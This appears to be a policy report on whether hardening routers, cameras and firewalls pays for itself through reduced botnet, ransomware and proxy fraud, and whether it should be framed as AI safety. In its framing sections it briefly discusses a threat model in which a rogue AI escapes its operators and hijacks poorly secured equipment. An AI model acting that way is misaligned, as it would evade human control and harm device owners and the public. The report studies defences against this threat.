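# Is device hardening worth doing for today's cybercrime alone, and should it be presented as AI safety?

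## The argument and the terms it uses

Device hardening means changing connected equipment, such as home routers, security cameras, TV boxes, company firewalls and servers, to make it harder for outsiders to take over. The usual reason to do it is to prevent crime, since criminals use hijacked equipment to extort companies, knock websites offline and disguise fraud. A newer reason is that an artificial intelligence (AI) system that escaped its operators' control might need to act through other people's computers, and neglected ones are the easiest to take over. Together, these reasons make an appealing argument that hardening prevents enough crime to justify its cost, so governments should push for it regardless of what anyone believes about AI.

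The AI setting comes from Vitalik Buterin, co-founder of the Ethereum blockchain. In *d/acc*, Buterin (2025) restated a programme he had launched under that name a year earlier. The name is short for decentralised and democratic, differential defensive acceleration, which means speeding technology up while favouring technologies that protect people over those that harm them, and technologies that spread power over those that concentrate it. Critics from the AI safety community had told him this was too slow. They argued that if human-level AI is three years away and superintelligence another three, building good defences isn't enough, and somebody also has to slow the dangerous work down. Buterin thought this the most compelling objection he had received, and he answered it with two strategies. The first was legal liability, and the second, to be used only if liability proved too weak, was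 a way to cut the world's available computing power by 90 to 99% for a year or two.

Proposals for AI liability usually aim at the people who use an AI system, the companies that offer it as a service, or the developers who build it. Buterin likes liability on users best, since users decide what the system does, but he concedes that some of them will be too poor or too anonymous to pay for a catastrophe. So he went looking for parties with more money. One idea he considered under-explored was "liability on owners or operators of any equipment that an AI takes over", by hacking for instance, in the course of some catastrophically harmful action. His stated aim was a very broad incentive to make the world's infrastructure, especially in computing and biology, as secure as possible. (The liability starts only with an AI catastrophe, so ordinary botnet crime would never trigger it, which matters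 a good deal once one looks for hidden costs.)

He described both strategies as temporary stopgaps, reasoning that whatever a supercomputer can do today, a laptop will probably be able to do in five years. He also warned against too much enthusiasm for putting liability everywhere. In his scheme, liability is meant to get people to adopt defences. An AI that took over the world might do so by hacking computers, making a plague or persuading people, and he proposes cyber-defence to counter the hacking.

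Buterin does not appeal to present-day crime in his liability passage. He comes closest elsewhere in the essay, where he argues that the tools for surviving and thriving tend to be the same, and that better software security both protects cryptocurrency wallets and reduces society's exposure to cyberattacks, including those by a superintelligent AI. The no-regret argument relies on that double benefit without taking the catastrophe as a premise. Its appeal is that people who never settle when superintelligence will arrive, which Buterin says could be in five years or in fifty, might still agree on securing routers.

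### How criminals hijack a device, and what hardening changes

Most hijackings don't target a particular victim. The attacker runs a program that tries millions of internet addresses and records which ones respond and what kind of device is at each. The program then tries to get in, often by logging in with the username and password that the maker set on every unit of that model and the owner never changed. If that fails, it exploits a published flaw in the device's software. The maker may have issued a fix that nobody installed, or may have stopped issuing fixes for that model, in which case the device is unsupported and the flaw is permanent. Some cheap TV boxes arrive with malicious software already installed, so the attacker doesn't need to break in.

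Once inside, the program downloads a small piece of software that connects to a server the attacker controls and waits for commands. The owner usually notices nothing, because the camera or router keeps working. On many small devices this software is held only in working memory, so unplugging the device removes it, but the weakness remains and the next scan finds it again.

Hardening closes common openings for hijacking. Unique passwords stop programs that log in with factory-default passwords. Automatic security updates install fixes that the owner would have ignored. Closing remote access stops the device from accepting unsolicited connections from the internet, whatever other flaws it has. Makers can cheaply build unique passwords and automatic updates into new models, but not into equipment already in people's homes and offices. For an unsupported device, the only lasting remedy is often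 replacement, which is expensive. These measures make hijacking rarer and harder, but they don't stop an attacker who knows a flaw that nobody has reported yet or who tricks the owner into installing something.

Criminals mostly want routers in bulk, to build a botnet, which is a group of hijacked devices that one operator controls remotely. The classic use of a botnet is a DDoS (distributed denial of service) attack, in which many machines flood a target with traffic until it stops working. A single hijacked camera sends very little traffic, but a hundred thousand can send more than most websites can absorb. The victim can't simply block the sender, because the traffic comes from a hundred thousand ordinary addresses.

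The operator can also rent the devices out as residential proxies, which pass a customer's traffic through other people's home connections so that it seems to come from an ordinary household. Some proxy services recruit willing households in exchange for a small payment or a free app, while others use hijacked equipment. The customer may want to log in to a stolen bank account from an address in the victim's own town, or open a thousand fake accounts, each from a different home. The customer is paying for the household's good reputation, and the amount of traffic hardly matters.

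Ransomware is malicious software that encrypts a victim's files so that criminals can charge for the key. They now often copy the files first and threaten to publish them as well. A botnet operator needs thousands of devices, but a ransomware criminal needs only one that is well placed. This is usually an edge device, which sits between an organisation's network and the internet, such as a firewall or the VPN appliance through which staff connect from home. After taking it over, the criminal collects passwords, moves to the servers that hold the valuable data and the backups, and encrypts them.

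That difference matters for policy because it changes who is harmed by neglect. A company that leaves its firewall unpatched is the first to suffer when ransomware arrives, so it has its own reason to fix it. That reason is weaker than it should be, because the company's customers, or a hospital's patients, suffer too. A household whose router helps flood a stranger's website loses almost nothing. Economists call this kind of harm an externality because it falls on people other than the one whose choice causes it. Owners will buy too little protection against such harm even when protection is cheap, which is the best reason to expect that worthwhile hardening remains undone.

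### What "no-regret" means

The term "no-regrets" comes from climate policy, where officials similarly had to make costly decisions about a danger whose size people disputed. The IPCC, the United Nations panel that reviews climate science, defines a no-regrets policy in the glossary of its 2007 assessment as one with net social or economic benefits "irrespective of whether or not anthropogenic climate change occurs". The World Bank's wording, which the conservation body IUCN quotes in *Ecosystem based Adaptation* (2014), is "justified under all plausible future scenarios, including the absence of manmade climate change". Both definitions are demanding because they require the policy to be worthwhile even if the danger never materializes.

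NAB, Vanuatu's national advisory board on climate change, describes on its website a simple way to run the test for measures that cut emissions. It is to add up the side benefits, such as lower energy bills and cleaner local air, without the climate benefit, and check whether the total still covers the cost. For device hardening, the side benefit is a reduction in present-day crime, and the benefit left out is the one for AI safety. A no-regret measure is therefore one whose effect on present-day crime is enough to cover its cost.

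"Low-regret" is harder to define. The IPCC's *Summary for Policymakers* of 2022 defines a low-regret option as one with net benefits under current climate change and a range of future scenarios. The definition doesn't cover a world without climate change. This report uses a looser sense that is more useful for AI policy. A low-regret measure may not be worth its cost for crime prevention alone, but it loses little if the AI risk never appears. For example, replacing every old router in a country might cost somewhat more than the crime it prevents. That would be a defensible low-regret purchase, rather like insurance, but justifying it would require some belief about AI, which a no-regret measure doesn't need.

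People also use the stricter term loosely. The same IUCN paper reports a working definition, drawn up with two United Nations agencies for a mountain project, that includes measures that "do not worsen vulnerabilities to climate change". By that standard almost anything harmless qualifies, whatever it costs. IUCN also wants an economic analysis before anyone spends scarce money, and a do-no-harm rule at every stage. The IPCC's example of what can go wrong is the sea wall, which protects people and property in the short term but can lock a community into a more exposed position later.

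Two further points from the climate literature apply here. First, New, Reckien and colleagues, in *Decision-Making Options for Managing Risk*, a chapter of the IPCC's 2022 report, judged with only medium confidence that looking for no-regret options is "a useful starting point under deep uncertainty". Treating them as a starting point seems about right. Second, if a measure really is worthwhile in every future, there should be a reason why nobody has done it yet. IUCN lists shortages of money and technology, lack of information, the difficulty of arranging things at small scale, and legal or institutional obstacles. Hardening has decent explanations of this type, since most households don't know that their router is out of support, and the harm falls on strangers. But where nobody can name the obstacle, it is more likely that somebody has left out a cost.

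### The same term in AI policy

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton University, brought the no-regret label to AI in April 2025. In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), an essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, they argued that AI will change society over decades, much as electricity did, and that runaway superintelligence is a speculative risk. Their view therefore differs greatly from that of Buterin's critics. When experts continue to disagree, they argue, a government should not simply compromise between the positions, because some defences against superintelligence make ordinary AI harms worse, and vice versa. They also reject multiplying each outcome's value by its probability, because nobody has the past cases or precise model needed to derive the probabilities, and forecasters' personal guesses often differ by orders of magnitude.

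Their alternative is resilience: acting before harm occurs so as to be better placed to limit it. They sort resilience policies into four groups.

- Broad societal resilience, which includes protecting the free press and equitable labour markets.
- Prerequisites for technical defence and good policymaking, such as research funding, transparency requirements for developers of high-stakes systems, technical expertise in government, international cooperation and AI literacy.
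- Interventions that would help regardless of the future of AI. Here they put early-warning systems, defences against identified AI risks, incentives for defenders such as software developers to adopt AI, reporting of adverse events, and legal protection for researchers and whistleblowers.
- Measures that help if AI is normal technology but might make a superintelligence harder to control, for instance open model releases and several competing regulators in place of one.

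They call all the interventions except the last group "no regret" and hope that people with very different beliefs about AI can agree on these interventions. The list does not name device hardening. It would fit best among the interventions that help regardless of AI's future, because it defends against both AI-enabled and ordinary hacking.

Narayanan and Kapoor use the term more loosely than the IPCC does, though. A policy that helps in every future may still cost more than it is worth in all of them. They give no costs for the items on their list, which is unsurprising given their doubts about AI cost-benefit analysis. Those doubts are a weaker reason to leave out the costs of hardening, because the crime side of the calculation involves losses that have already happened. In the same essay, they also warn against reframing existing risks as AI risks, so they may not support presenting router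 security as AI safety.

### Three claims that sound like one

People who say that hardening is worth doing "for AI and for crime" may be making any of three claims.

1. Hardening pays on crime alone. If *B* is the value of the crime prevented and *C* the full cost, then *B* is greater than *C*, with nothing added for AI.
2. Hardening also lowers AI risk. A rogue AI agent, meaning an AI system that acts on computers without the authorisation of the people responsible for it, finds fewer machines to take over or gets less out of them. The reduction in expected harm, *R*, is greater than zero.
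3. Hardening is a good use of effort meant for AI safety. Per dollar, or per hour of a minister's attention, it lowers AI risk by more than the best alternative use of the same dollar or hour would.

Each claim requires different evidence. Claim 1 rests on crime figures, prices and some estimate of how many attackers would find another way. Claim 2 rests on an account of what a rogue agent would want from a hijacked device, which is much more speculative. Claim 3 requires that account as well, plus a comparison with everything else an AI safety budget could buy. It also depends on what would have happened anyway. If a government was already about to require unique passwords to prevent fraud, an AI safety group that spent a year campaigning for the same rule would not have reduced AI risk.

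AI-assisted crime belongs under claim 1. This includes the losses caused by a ransomware gang that uses a language model to write its software. Claim 2 covers only agents that nobody responsible has authorised. Without this rule, readers could count the same loss twice, once as crime and once as AI risk.

An example with invented figures shows how claim 1 can be true while claim 3 is false. Suppose an internet provider could replace 100,000 unsupported routers for $6 million, and the new ones would prevent $9 million of fraud and DDoS damage over their lifetime. Claim 1 holds, because the replacement gains $3 million. Suppose also that a foundation pays for it with money reserved for AI safety. If the world has 50 million equally vulnerable routers, a rogue agent looking for machines has 0.2% fewer to choose from, so claim 2 barely holds. The risk falls by less than 0.2%, because an agent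 that needs a few thousand machines can still find them. If the same $6 million would have paid for a team whose work made such an agent 1% less likely to get loose, the foundation has bought at most a fifth of the safety it could have had, and claim 3 is false. The routers were still worth replacing, but the money should have come from a crime-prevention budget.

The reverse can also happen. Hardening a small class of equipment, such as the servers that could run a large AI model, might prevent too little crime to cover its cost and still be one of the cheaper ways to hinder a rogue agent. Claim 3 would then be true and claim 1 false, and whoever proposed the measure would have to defend it openly on AI grounds because they couldn't call it no-regret.

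These points suggest an order for judging any particular measure. The first step is to count the crime that depends on hijacked equipment, which is less than all cybercrime. The second is to compare the part of that crime the measure would prevent with what the measure costs, leaving AI out. The third is to look for reasons to regret the measure that this comparison missed, such as costs to people it left out. The fourth is to estimate what the measure adds against AI agents and whether it beats other uses of AI safety effort. The last is to ask whether calling the measure AI safety wins it support and whether the name changes which devices get hardened.

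## Counting the crime that depends on hijacked equipment

The FBI's *2025 IC3 Annual Report* (2026) puts the losses reported to its Internet Crime Complaint Center (IC3) in 2025 at $20.877 billion, 26% more than the year before. Device hardening would not prevent most of these losses, because they came from criminals persuading victims to send money, and a secure router does not stop its owner from making a bank transfer.

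A loss belongs in the count only if the criminal took over somebody's equipment to cause it, which leaves mainly DDoS attacks, ransomware and fraud through residential proxies. Even for these crimes, the loss is an upper limit on what hardening could save, since some criminals would have found another method.

### DDoS attacks

Netscout, which sells protection against DDoS attacks, counted more than 9.1 million of them worldwide between January and June 2026, nearly a quarter more than in the same months of 2025. The number of the largest attacks, those above one terabit (a trillion bits) per second or one billion packets per second, rose by 1,286%. According to Help Net Security's *DDoS attacks can knock services offline before links reach capacity*, much of that growth came from the operators of a few botnets, including Aisuru, Kimwolf and Jackskid, and from their successors.

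Netscout counts packets as well as bits because a firewall has to process every packet it receives. A flood of tiny packets can exhaust the firewall while the internet connection behind it still has spare capacity. Netscout also saw attacks of billions of packets per second overwhelm line cards, the components that handle connections inside large routers. When a line card fails, it can disconnect customers who weren't being attacked, and they probably don't appear in anyone's loss figures.

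The count of 9.1 million attacks doesn't separate out those that came from hijacked devices. The closest evidence is that 64.4% were direct-path attacks, in which machines send traffic straight to the target. Botnets attack this way, but so can servers that the attacker has rented. In the other main method, reflection, the attacker sends forged requests to badly configured servers, which send much larger replies to the victim. Fixing those servers would help, but they are not hijacked devices.

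Seizures provide better evidence about botnets. On 19 March 2026, American, Canadian and German authorities acted against four botnets called Aisuru, Kimwolf, JackSkid and Mossad. According to the U.S. Justice Department's *Authorities disrupt world’s largest IoT DDoS botnets* (2026), the four had hijacked more than three million devices, mostly products such as digital video recorders, webcams and Wi-Fi routers. Investigators seized internet domains and virtual servers that were part of the botnets' control system. Some attacks had reached about 30 terabits per second, a record. Court documents attribute more than 200,000 attack commands to Aisuru, 90,000 to JackSkid, 25,000 to Kimwolf and 1,000 to Mossad.

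That makes at least 316,000 commands. Even if the operators had issued all of them within six months and each had produced one attack, the resulting attacks would equal only about 3.5% of those Netscout counted in the first half of 2026. The comparison is rough, because the periods differ and one command may set off several attacks. But it suggests the famous botnets matter more for the size of the worst attacks than for the total number. Smaller botnets account for an unknown share of the rest.

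The cost of these attacks is even harder to estimate. The Justice Department says some victims reported tens of thousands of dollars in losses and repair costs. Victims who report losses are likely to be the ones who suffered badly, and many attacks fail or hit the same target again, so the $3.2 billion obtained by multiplying 316,000 commands by $10,000 is worthless as an estimate. IC3 recorded only $13.9 million in its botnet category for 2025, from 715 complaints, but a company whose website went down for an afternoon has little reason to file a complaint. The true annual loss is probably between $13.9 million and $3.2 billion, a range too wide to be of much use.

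The way Kimwolf spread shows which kinds of hardening would have mattered. A home router normally blocks unsolicited connections from outside, which gives a weak device behind it some protection. In January 2026, Synthient, a company that tracks proxy services, discovered how the criminals got past this. They tunnelled through a residential proxy service called IPIDEA, whose software was already running on people's TV boxes (KrebsOnSecurity, 2026). That put them inside the home network, where they infected other Android devices. Closing remote access on the router wouldn't have stopped them, because they came in through the proxy software on the TV box. It helped that dozens of proxy providers fixed their own networks after Synthient published its research. KrebsOnSecurity later wrote that Kimwolf then broke up into smaller botnets, and that network operators found their attacks far easier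 to manage.

Woollacott (2026), in *‘Attackers are steering their botnets with greater precision and control’*, reported that Link11, a German company that also sells DDoS protection, recorded 42% fewer attacks on European organisations in the first half of 2026, but new highs in bandwidth, packet rate and total data volume. This count and the other company's rising one may both be accurate, since each company sees a different part of the internet. Both companies report that the strongest attacks are getting stronger, though worry about such attacks also helps them sell their products.

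Woollacott links the greater intensity to very large botnets and hijacked cloud servers. A server in a data centre has a much faster connection than a home camera, so an attacker needs far fewer servers than cameras. Securing servers is also device hardening, but it involves different owners and costs. The benefits of replacing household routers don't include stopping attacks launched from the cloud.

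### Ransomware

Ransomware is usually measured by how much victims pay. Rapid7, a security company, estimated that ransomware groups took in $529.2 million in the first quarter of 2026, almost 40% more than a year earlier, according to TechRadar's *Ransomware groups grow revenue by almost 40% in Q1 2026* (2026). A full year at that rate would total about $2.1 billion. But this is one vendor's estimate for a single quarter, and a few large payments can distort the figures. In the second quarter, for example, one group's campaign against prominent law firms sharply raised the average payment, according to *Adverse cyber extortions are more common than commonly advised* (2026) by Coveware, which helps companies respond to extortion. The median payment is steadier, at $139,875 in Verizon's *2026 Data Breach Investigations Report* (2026), down from $150,000 in the previous edition.

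Ransom payments understate the harm because most victims don't pay. In Verizon's data, 69% refused. At-Bay (2026), which sells cyber insurance together with security services, found that attackers got nothing 68% of the time. Chainalysis, which traces cryptocurrency, found that 28% of victims paid in 2025, according to TechNadu's *Kaspersky 2026 Ransomware Report Details Shifting Threats*. A hospital that refuses to pay still loses days of work and has to rebuild its systems, and the same may happen to one that pays.

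The FBI figures are lower still. IC3 recorded $32.3 million in ransomware losses in 2025 from 3,611 complaints, or about $9,000 each. The FBI warns that this total normally excludes lost business, time, wages, files and equipment, as well as the cost of outside help. Some victims report no loss at all, and others go directly to an FBI field office, whose cases IC3 doesn't count. At-Bay's average ransomware claim in 2025 cost $508,000, according to Help Net Security's *Ransomware, fraud, and lawsuits drive cyber insurance claims to new peaks*. If every IC3 complainant had lost that much, the total would be $1.8 billion, almost 57 times what IC3 recorded. That shouldn't be used as an estimate, since companies that buy cyber insurance may differ from those that complain to the FBI, but it does show that the official figure captures little of the loss.

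How much of this harm hardening could prevent depends on how the criminals got in, and the sources disagree about that more than about anything else in the count.

Verizon has the largest collection, with more than 22,000 confirmed data breaches from roughly the year to autumn 2025. Verizon sells network and security services, but it pools records from almost a hundred contributors, including police forces and insurance brokers. Attackers began 31% of the breaches by exploiting a software flaw, 16% by phishing and 13% with a stolen login. Another 6% began with pretexting, in which the attacker invents a story, often over the phone, to win an employee's trust. This was the first time in the report's 19-year history that exploited flaws were the most common way in, according to Help Net Security's *Verizon DBIR* (2026).

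Verizon's 31% figure covers breaches of all kinds, and ransomware featured in only 48% of them. It also counts flaws in any software, not just in edge devices such as firewalls. ASIS International reported that in Verizon's 2025 edition, edge devices and VPNs made up 22% of the targets in attacks that exploited a flaw, up from 3% a year earlier. Applying that 22% to the 31% suggests that about 7% of breaches start with a flaw in an edge device or VPN, but this is a rough estimate because the two figures come from different years.

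In At-Bay's insurance claims, by contrast, attackers entered through remote access services in 87% of ransomware claims in 2025. They entered through VPNs in 73% of the cases where investigators identified the entry point, up from 38% in 2023. One ransomware claim in three involved a device from SonicWall, which makes firewalls and VPN appliances. At-Bay sells security services, but it also pays the claims, so it has a strong reason to find out what went wrong. Across all claims in At-Bay's *InsurSec Report 2026* (2026), 52% began with email, but those that began with remote access were the costliest on average, at $433,000.

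Much of the gap between 7% and 73% probably comes from what each figure includes. At-Bay counts an attack through a VPN whether the criminal exploited a flaw in the appliance or logged in with an employee's stolen password. Security updates prevent only the first. The usual defence against the second is multifactor authentication, which requires proof of identity beyond the password. Stolen passwords are a large part of the problem. TechNadu reports that access brokers, criminals who break into networks and sell the access to others, prefer VPNs and remote desktop connections and rely heavily on passwords that other criminals have collected.

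Access brokers also make the entry point harder to establish. SANS reports that "prior compromise" accounted for 30% of entry points in the latest data from Mandiant, Google's incident-response business, up from 15%. In those cases, one criminal had already broken in and handed the access to another. The category doesn't show whether the original opening was, for example, an old firewall or a careless click.

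There are also signs that criminals are moving away from equipment altogether. Veeam's *Cyber Extortion Review* (2026), which draws on cases handled by its subsidiary Coveware, reports that remote access was the most successful route until recently, but that attackers are now returning to deception. Silent Ransom, the group that went after the law firms, phones employees, pretends to be IT support and talks them into handing over a login. It has also sent people to enter premises. A 2026 survey by the security company Sophos apparently also put email, phishing and stolen logins ahead of exploited flaws, though the only source for it here is a short summary by CraftedSignal, a site that collects security news.

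Updates also come too late for some flaws. In late 2025 the Cl0p gang used a flaw in Oracle E-Business Suite, a program that companies use to run their operations, to steal data from many organisations at once. Coveware's *Why Zero-Day Downstream Mass Data Extortion Campaigns are Losing Their Bite* (2026) describes the method, which starts with buying knowledge of a flaw the maker hasn't yet fixed. No customer could have installed an update in time, and the program isn't an edge device.

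Even so, plenty of avoidable neglect remains. The US government's cybersecurity agency keeps a list of flaws that attackers are known to exploit. Verizon found that organisations had completely fixed only 26% of the listed flaws on their systems in 2025, down from 38%. The median time to a complete fix rose from 32 days to 43, perhaps partly because the typical organisation had 50% more of these flaws to fix.

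A third is a defensible working figure for the share of ransomware that hardening could affect. It is close to Verizon's 31%. That figure is too high in one respect, because it includes flaws in software that isn't on the relevant kind of connected equipment, and too low in another, because closing unnecessary remote access would also stop some criminals with stolen passwords. The evidence is consistent with anything from under a tenth to almost three quarters, so any calculation that uses a single figure should be repeated with others from that range.

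### Fraud through residential proxies

In account takeover, a criminal with a stolen password logs in through a household internet address near the victim, which the bank is less likely to flag, as the FBI's *Evading Residential Proxy Networks* (2026) confirms. Proxies also help criminals guess passwords. A website may lock out an address after several failed attempts, so the criminal spreads the attempts over thousands of household addresses to keep each one below the limit.

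Advertising fraud uses the same disguise. Advertisers pay for people to see or click on their advertisements. A fraudster sets up an app or website, sends automated visitors to it and collects the money. The advertising company would quickly notice if all the visitors came from one data centre, so the fraudster routes them through hijacked devices in, say, fifty thousand homes, which makes them look like real people.

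The scale of this business became clearer on 2 July 2026, when the FBI and its partners seized hundreds of internet domains belonging to NetNut, a proxy service run by the Nasdaq-listed Israeli company Alarum Technologies. NetNut drew its addresses from a botnet called Popa, made up largely of smart TVs and streaming boxes. Google Threat Intelligence Group's *Google’s Continued Disruption of Malicious Residential Proxy Networks* (2026) estimates that the network had at least two million devices. In one week in June, Google's researchers saw 316 separate groups of attackers, including criminals and spies, using addresses they suspected were NetNut's. Alarum's lawyer responded that the company took the matter seriously and would cooperate with investigators.

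Google's account is good evidence that many attackers used the network, but it doesn't estimate the value of what they stole or mention advertising fraud. KrebsOnSecurity lists advertising fraud, account takeover and mass copying of website content as the main uses of NetNut's connections. Google and the security firms that investigated NetNut all have some commercial interest in the subject. Google, for instance, certifies Android devices and advises people to buy certified ones. But the FBI had to obtain legal authority for the seizures, so the companies probably didn't invent the problem.

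A smaller case better connects hijacked devices with actual losses. In March 2026 the authorities shut down SocksEscort, a proxy service that infected home and small-business routers and sold access to them. The IRS's *Authorities dismantle global malicious proxy service that deployed malware* (2026) names some of the frauds that SocksEscort's customers committed.

- A New York customer of a cryptocurrency exchange lost $1 million.
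- A manufacturing business in Pennsylvania lost $700,000.
- Current and former members of the US armed forces who held a military store card lost $100,000.

The service had offered about 369,000 addresses since 2020, but in February 2026 it listed around 8,000 infected routers, 2,500 of them in the United States. Popa was about 250 times as large, yet SocksEscort's customers cost Americans millions of dollars, according to court documents. The number of devices in a network is therefore a poor guide to the harm it does. The case also fits the argument for replacing old equipment particularly well. A separate FBI alert describes criminals exploiting known flaws in routers that no longer get regular security updates, then selling access to them as residential proxies.

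Many other proxy addresses come from willing households, or from people who accepted the terms of a free VPN without reading them. Spur, another company that tracks proxies, reports that 42% of the apps available for LG's smart TVs contain code that can turn the television into a permanent proxy, as do more than a quarter of those for Samsung's. Unique passwords and automatic updates won't remove software that the owner chose to install. They also won't help much with TV boxes that arrive infected, which the FBI's *Home Internet Connected Devices Facilitate Criminal Activity* (2025) describes in connection with the BADBOX 2.0 botnet. Stopping those boxes requires action against the maker or the shop.

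The available loss figures don't distinguish between these sources of addresses. IC3 received about 4,700 complaints of account takeover in 2025, with losses of $359.7 million, or roughly $77,000 each. It doesn't report how many of the criminals used a residential proxy, or how many of those proxies were hijacked. The FBI's warning about this kind of fraud concerns callers who pretend to work for the victim's bank, which suggests that deceiving the victim is often the hardest part of the crime. These sources give no dependable total for advertising fraud, whose victims are companies that may not know they have been cheated.

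### Which reported losses hardening could reduce

Three of the FBI's IC3 categories concern attacks on equipment fairly directly: ransomware ($32.3 million), malware ($19.4 million) and botnets ($13.9 million). Together they come to $65.5 million, or 0.3% of reported losses.

A second group of crimes might involve hijacked equipment in some cases. It includes personal data breaches ($1.31 billion), data breaches at organisations ($435 million), credit card and cheque fraud ($283 million), phishing ($216 million) and identity theft ($186 million). Adding these to the first group gives $2.5 billion, or 12% of the total. The FBI describes account takeover as a trend and doesn't list it as a separate crime type, so those losses may already be counted in one of these categories or in another. If none of them are in the $2.5 billion, adding them would raise the share to about 14%. Either way, the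 share is a generous upper limit, because a criminal can obtain personal data by tricking an employee and can commit card fraud without touching anyone's router.

Business email compromise, in which a criminal impersonates a supplier, lawyer or executive to get someone to pay money into the wrong account, is the difficult case. It cost complainants $3.05 billion in 2025. The decisive step is usually deception, but sometimes the criminal first breaks into a real mailbox, possibly through a residential proxy. Including all of these losses would raise the ceiling from 14% to 28%, which the available evidence doesn't support. Leaving them all out probably makes the ceiling slightly too low.

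The largest categories are much easier to judge. Investment scams cost $8.65 billion, and cryptocurrency schemes account for $7.2 billion in losses on their own. In a typical scheme the criminal makes contact by text message or on a dating app, builds trust over weeks, and directs the victim to a false trading site that displays imaginary profits. The victim sends the money willingly. Many of the people running these schemes are themselves victims of human trafficking, held in compounds in Southeast Asia. Together with tech-support scams, romance scams and government impersonation, investment scams make up $12.5 billion, or 60% of all the losses. Some of these criminals may hide behind a household address, but the scam would work without one. (IC3 also labels $893 million of its losses as AI-related, but this is AI-assisted crime and so belongs with the rest.)

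The complaint figures also undercount some losses, because they include only what victims choose to report to the FBI, and CyberScoop points out that an unknown number never do. The gap is clearest for ransomware, with $32 million in reported losses compared with an estimated half a billion dollars in payments worldwide in a single quarter. That undercount should be corrected by estimating ransomware losses more accurately, not by adding losses from fake cryptocurrency investments.

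The table collects the results. Adding up the second column would be meaningless because the figures cover different places and periods, and some losses may appear under more than one crime.

| Crime | Gross loss or volume | Share involving equipment that hardening could protect | Quality of the evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| DDoS attacks | Over 9.1 million attacks worldwide, January to June 2026 (Help Net Security, from Netscout). No credible total in money | Unknown overall. Probably high for the largest attacks, with cloud servers playing a growing part | Good on the big botnets, thanks to court documents. Attack counts come from sellers of protection. Very poor on losses |
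| Ransomware | About $529 million in payments worldwide, first quarter of 2026 (TechRadar, from Rapid7). Full losses are higher | About a third as a working figure. The data allow anything from 7% to 73% | Fair. Large samples, but mostly from firms that sell security or insurance, and they often combine device flaws with stolen logins |
| Account takeover | $359.7 million reported in 2025 (FBI) | Unknown. Many criminals use proxies, but some proxy addresses come from willing households | Good for individual cases such as SocksEscort. Poor for the overall share |
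| Advertising fraud | No dependable total | Unknown | Poor. Journalists and security firms describe the method but not the losses |
| Investment, tech-support, romance and government-impersonation scams | $12.5 billion reported in 2025 (FBI) | Close to none | Good on how the scams work. The losses include only what victims report |

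## Calculating whether a measure pays on crime alone

Knowing roughly how much crime depends on hijacked equipment doesn't tell a government whether to ban shared passwords, or a company whether to replace its firewall. Any measure prevents only part of that crime, criminals will commit some of the prevented part in another way, and somebody has to pay for the measure. When it protects many devices, the calculation is:

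yearly net benefit = (compromised devices avoided) × (yearly harm per compromised device) × (1 − displacement) − yearly cost

A compromised device is one that an outsider has taken over. For a no-regret measure, the result should stay positive even with a pessimistic value for each term.

The number of compromised devices avoided is the number of devices in use multiplied by the fall in the share that criminals control. A device they control for six months counts as half. The best way to estimate the fall is to compare similar devices with and without the measure, on the same networks and in the same months. Comparing infections before and after a new rule is less reliable, since the police might have seized a large botnet in between.

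Yearly harm per compromised device is the total harm done through hijacked devices divided by the number of them. This is hard to estimate. Dividing the previous section's range for yearly DDoS losses by the three million devices in the Aisuru, Kimwolf, JackSkid and Mossad botnets gives $5 to $1,100 per device. Even a good average could mislead, because the relevant figure is how much less harm criminals do when they have one device fewer. That may be well below the average, since an operator with a million cameras can do almost as much harm after losing one.

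Displacement is the share of prevented attacks that criminals carry out anyway by switching to another device, victim or method. It is zero if they all give up, which leaves the measure its full benefit, and one if they all succeed elsewhere, in which case the measure only inconveniences them. It tends to be high when a close substitute is cheap, as when a DDoS customer can rent a different botnet for the same price. A substitute that does less damage should count only for the damage it does, so displacement of one half could mean that half the attacks continue and do full damage, or that all of them continue and do half the damage.

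Measuring displacement would require tracking what criminals do after one opportunity closes. Some ransomware gangs have returned to phone calls and deception, so it is unsafe to assume that displacement is zero, but this doesn't show how large it is. It is sensible to run the calculation at several displacement rates, including a high one.

Yearly cost includes all extra spending caused by the measure, whoever pays it, such as design, testing, updates, paperwork, enforcement, replacement equipment and installation time. It excludes what makers and owners would have spent anyway. If a maker raises its prices to recover the cost, buyers pay instead, but the cost to society is the same. The cost of a one-off purchase must be spread over its useful life, so a $15,000 appliance that lasts three years costs $5,000 a year.

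### A rule for new products

Suppose a rule adds $1 to the cost of each of the 50 million devices that a country buys every year. The devices last five years, so 250 million are in use once the rule has applied for long enough. The share under criminal control falls from 2% to 1%, which avoids 2.5 million compromised devices. (All these figures are invented.)

The rule costs $50 million a year. Dividing that by 2.5 million gives $20, so the rule breaks even if a compromised device does $20 of harm a year. If criminals carry out half the prevented attacks by other means, the break-even figure doubles to $40.

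The starting rate matters as much as the percentage improvement. If the rule cut the share of compromised devices from 0.2% to 0.1%, it would still halve the problem, but only 250,000 fewer devices would be compromised. Each would otherwise have to do $200 of harm a year to justify the cost.

Looking at the first year alone can also mislead. In that year only 50 million devices meet the rule, which avoids 500,000 compromised devices at a cost of $50 million, so the rule appears to break even at $100 per compromised device avoided. But each $1 buys five years of protection, so a fair calculation has to count all five.

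### Mistakes that inflate the result

Calculating the benefit from total losses is a common error. Americans reported $20.9 billion in losses to the FBI in 2025, but most of that money went to scammers who didn't need a hijacked device. Because the rule halves compromise, somebody who counted the whole sum could claim a benefit of more than $10 billion a year, or 200 times the cost.

Leaving out displacement is the same as setting it to zero. At $30 of harm per compromised device, the rule above appears to gain $25 million a year, but it loses $12.5 million a year if half the attacks happen anyway.

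Replacement costs are easy to forget because they don't appear in the maker's accounts. People may throw away or replace products that lose software support (Consumer Reports, 2025). Suppose a rule requiring makers to announce the end of support leads people to discard 2.5 million working devices a year, each with $10 of use left. That adds $25 million to the yearly cost and raises the break-even harm from $20 to $30, or from $40 to $60 if half the attacks are displaced.

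A calculation that contains any of these errors isn't necessarily wrong about whether the measure pays, but its margin can't be trusted.

### A firm's VPN appliance

A single firm can use the simpler calculation in *Cyber Value At Risk Model for IoT Ecosystems* (Kucukkaya, Ozer and Ugurlu, 2025). The firm multiplies the probability of each kind of incident by its cost, then adds the results to get its total expected loss. A security purchase is worth making if it lowers that total by more than it costs.

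For example, a firm could replace its old VPN appliance for $5,000 a year and halve its chance of a $500,000 ransomware loss. If that chance is 1% a year, the expected loss falls from $5,000 to $2,500, so the replacement saves only half of what it costs. If the chance is 3%, the expected loss falls from $15,000 to $7,500, and the replacement saves $2,500 more than it costs. The firm breaks even at a 2% chance.

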